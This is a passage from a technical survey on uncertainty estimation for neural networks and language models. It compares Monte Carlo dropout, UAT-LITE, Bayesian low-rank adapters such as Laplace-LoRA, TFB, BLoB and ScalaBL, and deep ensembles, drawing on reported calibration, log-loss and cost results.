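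*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that, for networks of any architecture, copying every training example many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The proof assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay, which is how most people use dropout. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight decay should shrink as the dataset grows, but the dropout rate would still stay at the value the user chose.

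The reply is to fit the rate too. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is a degeneracy, because the network can then become more certain only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those to fit the data. Their training objective adds to the average loss, for each layer, a term proportional to

(1/N) · [ (l²(1 − p)/2) · ‖M‖² − K · H(p) ]

where N is the number of examples, l sets the strength of the prior, K is the number of units and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5 and pulls the rate towards that value. With more data the factor 1/N weakens the pull, and the rate falls. Since a unit that is either on or off gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, they replace the switch with a smooth one whose values lie mostly near 0 and 1. On points scattered around a straight line, the fitted rates fell from nearly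 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as well.

This answers the objection about the amount of data, but it makes choosing the rate part of training. Anyone who receives a trained network must either keep its dropout rate or search for a better one. Small changes in the rate can matter. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that 0.1 worked best for several networks on the small CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 on ImageNet did badly even at 0.1 and needed 0.05. *Rate-In* (2024) instead adapts the rates at inference, on the grounds that one fixed rate can add too much noise for some layers and inputs and too little for others.

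### Gaps in the data

A fitted dropout rate still applies to every input, so it does not by itself widen the spread where training data are missing. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. They compared these networks with a Gaussian process (a distribution over smooth functions that allows exact Bayesian inference) and a Bayesian network sampled by a slower, more accurate method. Both the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became much less certain inside the gap, but the spread of the dropout passes stayed almost constant, whether there were 15, 50 or 150 training points.

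Gal and Ghahramani had found more encouraging behaviour on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Beyond the end of the data, the spread grew with ReLU units, whose activations can increase without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, which level off. Growing activations may explain a wider spread far outside the data, but they would help little in a gap in the middle of it.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did rise in the gap. Such networks settle in different regions of weight space, and their predictions agree where there are data and diverge where there are none. The masks of a single network all remove units from the same trained solution. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly class Monte Carlo dropout as a method that samples around one solution, and they credit the strongest uncertainty estimates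 to methods that explicitly train several members, such as deep ensembles. Djupskås and colleagues used a toy problem with one or two input dimensions and a single dropout rate, so their results are weaker evidence about large networks than about the claim that dropout approximates a Gaussian process in general.

### Whether the method is Bayesian at all

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to the Bayesian justification for MC dropout. Suppose training sets a model's two weights to 3 and 2. Dropping individual weights can then produce only four settings: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). If the true weights are 2.9 and 2.1, the dropout distribution assigns them zero probability. For a model with ten weights, Le Folgoc and colleagues listed all 1,024 settings and found that none matched the function that had generated the data.

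Gal and Ghahramani described q as highly multimodal, meaning that it has many separate peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that q has these peaks even when the true posterior has only one, because their positions come from setting weights to zero, not from the data. They suggest interpreting dropout as finding a single best setting for the weights and then sampling the masks from a prior that is never updated.

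The zero probability does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on five points, and its estimates can still be useful. The placement of the points is the serious problem, because of it the Bayesian derivation gives no assurance that the spread has the right size or shape. A user has to check both on held-out data, as with any heuristic score.

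### Lower accuracy, and networks trained without dropout

Random masks can also make the predictions worse. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 transformers of up to 355 million parameters on true-or-false questions, then turned dropout on at inference at a rate of 0.1. Accuracy fell in ten of them. In the worst case, a RoBERTa model already specialised in question answering, it dropped from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing.

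These figures probably overstate the harm, because Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions before scoring them. Half of the ten declines were also smaller than 4.4 points, on a test set of only 200 questions. The drop to chance accuracy is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

If a network has no dropout layers, repeated passes are identical and the spread is zero, but the layers can be added after training. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the dropout rate that minimises the log loss on labelled data. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, found that this works only in a narrow range of rates. The network was not trained with missing units, so its errors increase quickly as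 the rate goes up. At very low rates the predictions stay good, but the passes differ too little to reflect the actual errors.

The remedy is to keep the dropout rate low and multiply the variance by a constant fitted on held-out examples, using the same formula as temperature scaling for numerical predictions. On eight standard regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks, dropout added after training was competitive with dropout used in training once this correction was applied. However, the constant that minimises the log loss does not always give the best calibration. The correction also adds a post-hoc fit to the repeated passes the method needs on every query.

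### UAT-LITE: using the variation inside the network

Monte Carlo dropout measures the variation between passes only after they have finished. UAT-LITE, Hossain and colleagues' method, feeds this variation back into the computation of BERT, a family of language models for classifying text.

BERT first turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers. Under dropout, this list differs from pass to pass. The uncertainty of token j is the standard deviation of each number over the M passes, averaged over the list:

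U(x_j) = (1/d) Σ_k Std_m(z_{j,k}^(m))

In the attention layers that follow, token i has a query vector Q_i, token j has a key vector K_j of length d_k, and their match gives a score, which UAT-LITE then shrinks:

a_ij = Q_i · K_j / √d_k

ã_ij = a_ij · exp(−λ u_ij)

A softmax over j turns the new scores into attention weights. The constant λ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly uncertainty affects the scores. The term u_ij can be the uncertainty of token i, that of token j, or their sum.

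Each pass requires U, which depends on all the passes. The method avoids this circularity with a lagged estimate, so pass m uses the standard deviations from passes 1 to m − 1. The estimate starts at zero, and a standard deviation needs at least two samples, so the first two passes are ordinary dropout passes.

The default version of the method sets u_ij = U(x_i), which multiplies all of token i's scores by the same factor and so amounts to temperature scaling of that token's attention. With scores of 4, 2 and 1 and an uncertainty of 0.4, the factor is exp(−0.2) = 0.82, and the attention weights change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.78, 0.15 and 0.07. An uncertain token spreads its attention more evenly, but other tokens attend to it as much as before, although Hossain and colleagues describe the method as reducing the influence of unstable tokens. The version with u_ij = U(x_j) reduces attention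 to unstable tokens, but only where the score is positive. Shrinking a negative score brings it closer to zero and gives the unstable token more attention.

It is also doubtful that U measures epistemic uncertainty. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 sets each embedding value z to 0 a tenth of the time and to z/0.9 otherwise, so its standard deviation is |z|/3. With many passes, U should therefore approach a third of the embedding's mean absolute value. Hossain and colleagues found almost no link between U and the embedding's length. U did rise with the mutual information of the final predictions on one dataset (a rank correlation of 0.41), but on another the correlation was only 0.17.

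### The comparison on BERT

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, on three tasks: deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence entails or contradicts another (MNLI), and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). The table gives the ECE.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
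| BERT-base | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 throughout | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| Dropout, UAT-LITE's rates | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Global dropout, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
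| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Variational last layer | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| SNGP | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

UAT-LITE lowers average ECE by 10%, although its abstract reports roughly 20%. The reduction is that large only on MNLI (22%), and calibration gets worse on SST-2. Temperature scaling cuts average ECE by two thirds with a single fitted number, and adding UAT-LITE to it brings no further improvement.

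Weighted attention does better than dropout alone at the same rates (0.096 against 0.116), which suggests that the weighting has some effect. But global dropout, which leaves attention unchanged, does better still, so the weighting may mostly be offsetting the harm from UAT-LITE's higher dropout rates, which go up to 0.3. The method turns into plain dropout as λ approaches zero, yet in a separate test with ten passes, the ECE stayed between 0.064 and 0.068 for λ from 0.1 to 1. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the setting, but we would also expect it if the weighting hardly mattered.

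On an A100 graphics processor, a batch of 32 texts took 63 milliseconds with plain BERT and 1,427 with UAT-LITE, or 22.7 times as long. UAT-LITE makes ten passes, so each must take more than twice as long as a plain BERT pass. Temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

Results for other models varied. In a test of five model sizes, UAT-LITE halved the ECE of BERT-base but raised that of BERT-large, the largest, from 0.152 to 0.172. Each figure comes from a single run, and the baselines vary between comparisons. BERT-base on SQuAD has a baseline ECE of 0.187 in the main comparison and 0.130 in another. The higher ECE on BERT-large is therefore weak evidence of a trend, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the method would help models of today's size.

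One result does favour UAT-LITE, though it too comes from a single run. On the medical questions of PubMedQA, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.114 to 0.128, while UAT-LITE lowered it to 0.103 and raised accuracy from 62% to 64%.

### Selective prediction

Temperature scaling has its greatest advantage on ECE. It cannot reduce refinement error, but a method that changes the attention, such as UAT-LITE, could in principle make the output more informative. If so, UAT-LITE should be better at deciding which answers to withhold. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) measures this. It is like the AUARC of the previous section but averages error rates instead of accuracies, so lower is better. Four of the datasets differ from the one the model was fine-tuned on.

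| Dataset | BERT-base | Temperature scaling | Dropout | UAT-LITE | UAT-LITE with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| HANS (shifted) | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| ANLI (shifted) | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| SNLI (shifted) | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| IMDb (shifted) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

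Most of the differences are tiny, but UAT-LITE is worse than the unmodified model on four of the six datasets and clearly better on none.

Hossain and colleagues put more weight on fixed confidence thresholds, where UAT-LITE accepts more answers than temperature scaling. On MNLI at a threshold of 0.9, plain BERT accepts 39% of its answers with 88% accuracy, UAT-LITE 32% with 89%, and temperature scaling 18% with 94%. These differences mostly reflect what a confidence of 0.9 means for each method. At a threshold of 0.8, temperature scaling accepts 38% of answers with 89% accuracy, about the same as plain BERT at 0.9. On SQuAD 2.0, temperature scaling accepts nothing at 0.9, which is reasonable because only 70% of the answers that plain BERT gives with at least 90% confidence are right.

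UAT-LITE's most striking gain is on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that look as if one entails the other because they share words. When there is no entailment, plain BERT usually predicts one anyway. UAT-LITE raised accuracy on these pairs from 18% to 30% in the category of overlapping words, and from 34% to 56% in the category based on sentence structure. But overall accuracy stayed at 48%, because losses on pairs with a real entailment cancelled out the gains. In the category of overlapping words, accuracy on real entailments fell from about 83% to 67%. The model answered "no entailment" more often without getting better at telling the two cases apart.

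Temperature scaling produced a smaller shift in the same direction, even though it cannot change which of BERT's three classes has the highest probability. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" have to be merged. If their probabilities are added, flattening the output favours the merged class. Combining both methods lowered the ECE on HANS to 0.191, from 0.228 with scaling alone. The log loss was still 0.82, worse than the 0.69 from always giving each label 50%.

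## Bayesian low-rank adapters: a distribution over weights, fitted after or during fine-tuning

Monte Carlo dropout draws weights from a distribution whose width depends mainly on the dropout rate. A Bayesian method fits the width to the training data, so weights that the data constrain tightly vary little and the others vary more. This is impractical for all the billions of weights in a language model, but fine-tuning usually trains only a small add-on, called an adapter, and a distribution over its weights is manageable. Some methods fit that distribution to a finished adapter and others learn it during fine-tuning. Both act on the adapter's weights, so we can compare the two stages without changing where the method acts.

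### Averaging over the posterior

For training data D, the ideal Bayesian prediction from the previous section is an integral over weight settings W:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

This is the posterior predictive integral. In practice, one draws N weight settings from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg note that with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and the epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

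The usual add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). It leaves a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀, with n rows and d columns, unchanged and learns two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is typically 8. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows, the adapter has 57,344 weights, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix.

Fine-tuning on little data tends to make a model overconfident. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on the 640 questions of Winogrande-Small, a two-option commonsense test. The model got 79% of the test questions right with an ECE of 20%, so its average confidence was close to 99%.

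### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns one trained setting of the weights, θ̂, into a distribution around it.

1. Assume that training has reached a peak of the log posterior. The slope there is zero, so near the peak log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ̂ | D) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂), where H is the matrix of curvatures.
2. Taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. A sharply curved direction gets a small variance because moving along it quickly worsens the fit.
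3. The curvature has two parts, H = F + λI. F is the curvature of the loss summed over the training examples, and λ comes from a Gaussian prior, which corresponds to weight decay.

Suppose a model has a single weight, each example adds 0.5 to the curvature, and λ is 1. With 100 examples, the variance is 1/51, or about 0.02. With 1,000, it is 1/501, or about 0.002. The spread therefore shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the spread from dropout at a fixed rate.

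The matrix H is impractically large, with 14 trillion entries for the 3.8 million adapter weights of Qwen2.5-7B. A Kronecker-factored approximation ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying each entry of one by the whole of the other gives a matrix as large as the layer's full curvature matrix. For an A matrix with 8 rows and 3,584 columns, the two smaller matrices together hold 13 million numbers, compared with 822 million in the full matrix. A last-layer version simplifies further by treating only the final layer's weights as uncertain.

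*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applied Kronecker-factored Laplace to the adapters in all layers, a method known as Laplace-LoRA. Ou and colleagues list Laplace-LoRA under fine-tuning but Kronecker-factored Laplace under post-hoc methods. Laplace-LoRA is post-hoc in the sense used here because it starts from a finished adapter and does not change its weights.

### A temperature for each input

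A distribution over weights becomes a distribution over logits. For small changes in the weights, the logits change almost linearly:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ̂(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) contains the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. The logits follow a Gaussian centred on the trained model's logits, with covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. Their variance is large when the answer to x depends on weights that remain uncertain after training.

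With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters. Let its mean be μ and its variance s². The prediction is the average of the logistic function σ(z) over this Gaussian, and a well-known approximation gives it in closed form:

1. Replace σ(z) by Φ(cz), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The two curves have the same slope at zero if c² = π/8.
2. Φ(cz) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable ε is below cz. Averaging over z gives the probability that ε − cz is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −cμ and variance 1 + c²s², so the average is Φ(cμ / √(1 + c²s²)).
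3. Changing Φ back into σ gives

p ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

The square root divides the logit exactly as a temperature would, but its value depends on the input through s². For μ = 4:

| Variance s² | Effective temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.65 |

A single global temperature must give all four inputs the same confidence because their logits are equal. The posterior can also reverse how two inputs rank by confidence. An input with μ = 3 and no variance gets a confidence of 0.95, while one with μ = 4 and s² = 10 gets only 0.86. In principle, then, a posterior can reduce refinement error, which temperature scaling cannot do.

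The effective temperature is never below 1, so in this approximation averaging can only lower confidence. If the fitted posterior is too wide, the model becomes underconfident. With more than two classes, one usually draws logits from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the results.

### One noise scale for a finished adapter

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, which adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter without using the curvature. The only number to choose is the noise scale, σ_q.

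The method first takes the singular value decomposition B = U diag(d) Vᵀ and rewrites the adapter BA as B′A′, where B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ_q/d_i to row i of A′. Multiplying by B′ cancels the d_i, so the noise in the full weight matrix is equally strong in every direction the adapter can reach. Uncertainty still varies between inputs because the logits are more sensitive to the weights for some inputs than for others.

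A binary search finds the largest σ_q that changes the log loss on a set of "anchor" examples by no more than a tolerance, by default 0.3% of the original loss. The search uses 500 training examples, runs for at most five rounds and requires no gradients. At inference, the method averages the outputs of ten passes, each with different noise.

Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex in σ_q near zero, the search is equivalent to a form of variational inference that minimises the log loss plus λ times the divergence from a prior. Each λ has a matching tolerance, but the proof does not justify 0.3% in particular. Ordinary variational inference sets λ to one over the number of training examples, and the matching tolerance shrinks at about the same rate. With a fixed tolerance, the noise has no built-in tendency to shrink as data accumulate.

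### Learning the distribution during fine-tuning

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions q and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. It relies on the identity

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | W)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so increasing the term in braces, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), brings q closer to the posterior, even though nobody can compute the posterior. Dropout training also approximately maximises a bound of this kind.

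*BLoB* (2024) gives every entry of A its own Gaussian, with a learned mean M and a learned standard deviation Ω, and leaves B deterministic. Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise ε and uses the weights

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ ε)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Because the randomness sits in ε, backpropagation can adjust both M and Ω. The objective is the ELBO with an adjustable factor β on the divergence, so the fitted distribution may be wider or narrower than the closest match to the posterior.

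ScalaBL (Samplawski et al.) places a vector s of only r random numbers between the two matrices, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, and maximises the same bound. Each adapted matrix needs 2r extra parameters, a mean and a variance for each entry of s. With r = 8 and 57 adapted matrices, Qwen2.5-7B needs 912 extra parameters in total.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random. Each factor has its own small random matrix U, nine by nine in the main tests. Learned projections expand U to the factor's full size, and the method then adds Gaussian noise. A normalizing flow, an invertible learned transformation, lets U follow a distribution more flexible than a Gaussian. The objective is again an ELBO, with one divergence term for U and another for the added noise. In an ablation, the flow raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6% but left ECE almost unchanged (5.8% and 5.7%).

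| Method | Stage | How it sets the distribution | Added numbers, 7B model | Samples per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Post-hoc | Curvature at the trained weights | About 5 million stored curvature values | Draws of logits, after computing J(x) |
| TFB | Post-hoc | Largest noise within a loss tolerance | One noise scale | 10 |
| BLoB | Training | ELBO over A | 1.6 million | 10 |
| ScalaBL | Training | ELBO over r numbers per matrix | 912 | 10 |
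| Bayesian-LoRA | Training | ELBO over U, with a flow | 0.42 million | 4 |

Although the methods add anywhere from 912 to 1.6 million parameters, their memory use can be similar because the frozen model takes up most of the space. When Samplawski and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, peak memory was 74.0 GB with BLoB and 72.4 GB with ScalaBL.

Queries are slow whether the distribution is fitted during or after fine-tuning. The adapters sit in every attention layer, so each weight sample needs its own pass through the network. Laplace-LoRA samples logits instead of weights, but computing the Jacobian J(x) requires backpropagation for every query. Lin and colleagues found that queries took 4.4 times as long as with an ordinary adapter for Laplace-LoRA, 2.8 times as long for Bayesian-LoRA and 6.3 times as long for BLoB, the last two with four samples each.

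### Does the noise have to be there during training?

Shi and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that comes close to isolating the effect of when the distribution is fitted. They added TFB's noise to an ordinary adapter and to one that kept BLoB's learned means but discarded its learned standard deviations. Each cell gives ECE in percent, then log loss.

| Adapter | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande-Medium | OpenBookQA |
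|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 / 1.20 | 13.8 / 0.68 | 9.8 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary, with TFB | 11.6 / 0.85 | 10.0 / 0.53 | 7.2 / 0.46 |
| BLoB's means only | 12.4 / 0.73 | 9.4 / 0.47 | 6.4 / 0.37 |
| BLoB's means, with TFB | 6.5 / 0.53 | 3.8 / 0.40 | 2.7 / 0.33 |
| BLoB | 5.4 / 0.51 | 4.3 / 0.43 | 2.9 / 0.34 |

(ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions with four options.)

Using only BLoB's means, which takes one pass per query, gives a lower log loss than using the ordinary adapter with ten noisy passes. Training under noise probably helps the adapter avoid solutions that work only with precise weights. Once the means are good, a single noise scale chosen afterwards does about as well as the separate standard deviation that BLoB learns for every entry of A. The exact shape of the distribution also seems to matter little in ScalaBL, where letting the random numbers correlate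 brought no consistent gain and raised ECE on Winogrande-Small from 8.9% to 13.3%.

On BoolQ, the largest training set, TFB's search for the noise scale took 1,452 seconds, and training the ordinary adapter it needs first took 6,489. Fine-tuning with BLoB took 7,251 seconds. On Winogrande-Small, the search alone took about three times as long as fine-tuning with BLoB.

### From 7 to 32 billion parameters

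Samplawski and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. These are the averages over the six sets, with accuracy and ECE in percent:

| Method | 7B: accuracy | ECE | Log loss | 32B: accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 87.9 | 10.1 | 0.88 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 0.38 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.9 | 10.0 | 0.84 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 0.37 |
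| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 88.2 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 93.3 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.6 | 15.5 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| BLoB | 88.0 | 3.7 | 0.29 | 92.6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 92.4 | 4.4 | 0.27 |

At 7 billion parameters, BLoB and ScalaBL cut the log loss by two thirds with hardly any change in accuracy, while dropout barely reduced it. Laplace-LoRA's calibration varied widely between datasets. It had the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA and BoolQ, but on ARC-Challenge its ECE was 37.9% with an accuracy of 85%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 15 of those points, so the model must have been severely underconfident, as one would expect from a posterior that is much too wide.

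At 32 billion parameters, Laplace-LoRA exceeded the 80 GB of memory on an A100 graphics processor, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time. The ordinary adapter was much better calibrated than at 7 billion, so there was less to correct. BLoB and ScalaBL, like dropout, sample around a single solution. The ensemble had both the lowest ECE and the lowest log loss on four of the six datasets. BLoB had slightly better averages than the ensemble because of Winogrande-Small, where its log loss was 0.44 and the ensemble's was 0.67. BLoB's accuracy on that dataset was 1.5 points lower than the ordinary adapter's.

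Most of the apparent gain from a distribution over weights in this comparison came from overfitting in the ordinary adapters. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, retrained the ordinary adapters for Qwen2.5-7B with a different learning-rate schedule and early stopping using held-out data. Their average log loss on the same six datasets was 0.35 instead of 0.88. BLoB, rerun with its original settings, reached 0.28, while ensembles of three and nine reached 0.30 and 0.29.

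### Against a single temperature

None of those comparisons includes temperature scaling. Lin and colleagues did include it, in tests on the older Llama-2-7B with the same six kinds of questions. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.9 | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 75.8 | 5.4 | 0.61 |
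| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1 | 4.8 | 0.57 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 78.0 | 5.0 | 0.56 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieves about nine tenths of the best Bayesian method's reduction in log loss. The 84% reduction in ECE reported in the Bayesian-LoRA abstract is relative to the ordinary adapter on Winogrande-Small. The reduction relative to temperature scaling is 62% on that dataset, and on ARC-Challenge Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is twice that of temperature scaling (9.2% against 4.6%). The two methods that learn a distribution during training do improve accuracy by about two points, which temperature scaling cannot do. Because temperature scaling should leave accuracy unchanged, the small difference between its accuracy and the ordinary adapter's suggests that the two rows come from different training runs.

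The Bayesian methods had a larger advantage on written solutions to mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-14B, the log loss was 2.17 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.96 after temperature scaling, 1.21 with BLoB, 0.81 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.51 with Bayesian-LoRA. The differences were smaller for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, where the log loss was 1.10 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.02 after temperature scaling and 0.72 with Bayesian-LoRA. This is the best evidence in these papers that a distribution over weights can correct errors that a single temperature cannot. But a fourfold reduction in log loss with almost no change in accuracy is surprising, and Lin and colleagues give no error ranges for these tests.

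An input-dependent temperature should help most under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. All five methods remained badly miscalibrated, with an average ECE of 35.5% for the ordinary adapter, 18.2% with temperature scaling, 17.2% with Laplace-LoRA, 19.2% with BLoB and 15.2% with Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling did about as well as Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, although Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed rescaling becomes outdated under a severe shift.

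### Little data, and choosing what to label

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) investigate in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* where the extra computation is worthwhile. They argue that the usual test sets are unsuitable because fine-tuning hardly changes the model. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They recommend that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier collect a validation set and fit a temperature. Samplawski also led the work on ScalaBL, which gives this advice some credibility.

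On nested training sets from Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary adapters when there were few examples. The advantage disappeared as the sets grew, which is how a posterior should behave.

They also tested medical images with added noise. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, whereas BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA gave wrong answers much higher entropy. Temperature scaling again did about as well.

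The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. Each method started with ten labelled examples, then repeatedly added the ten it ranked as most uncertain and retrained from scratch. The Bayesian methods ranked examples by mutual information, which requires several predictions per example. Ordinary and temperature-scaled adapters make only one, so they used its entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters, with ScalaBL among the strongest. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that a few dozen examples are too few for Laplace-LoRA to estimate the curvature well.

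This lower log loss could come from choosing better training examples or from averaging over weights when data are scarce. The experiment does not separate the two effects, because each method both chose its own examples and made its own test predictions. Training an ordinary adapter on the examples ScalaBL selected would separate them.

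## Deep ensembles: training several networks

A deep ensemble trains the whole network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Most of the weight-space methods covered so far instead start from one trained solution and vary the weights around it. An ensemble needs no prior, curvature matrix or dropout layers.

### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give the recipe:

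1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. For classifiers, the usual log loss already is one.
2. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on all the training data, in its own random order.
4. Average the M predicted probabilities.

For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. This worked better than training on squared error alone and using the spread of the five networks' means as the uncertainty.

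Older ensembles, such as random forests, usually train each member on a random resample of the data. Drawing N examples with replacement from a set of N gives each member only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made neural networks perform worse, and that random initialization and random data ordering gave enough variety without it.

On ImageNet, the first few extra networks brought most of the benefit:

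| Networks | Error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 |

Five networks achieve 88% of the reduction in log loss that ten do.

Another test gave pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions much faster than adding passes did for Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed confident about some of the letters. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement therefore helps to detect foreign inputs only if the networks can distinguish them from the training data.

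### Separate solutions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks trained to low loss from different random starts. The networks' predictions differed far more than those of checkpoints saved during a single training run. Their weight vectors were also nearly at right angles to each other, but this alone doesn't show that the networks learned different functions, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

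Earlier work had found curved paths of low loss connecting the valleys, although the loss rises along a straight line between two trained networks. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and showed that the predictions change along such a path, even though the accuracy hardly does. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well, but they differ on inputs for which the data do not determine the output.

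To see how much of this variety other methods capture, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions, a measure of disagreement that is zero when all predictors agree.

| Source of the predictors | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
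| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

No class fits a house number, so every answer is wrong and the predictions should ideally be highly uncertain. Predictors sampled from a Gaussian around one solution mostly make the same mistake.

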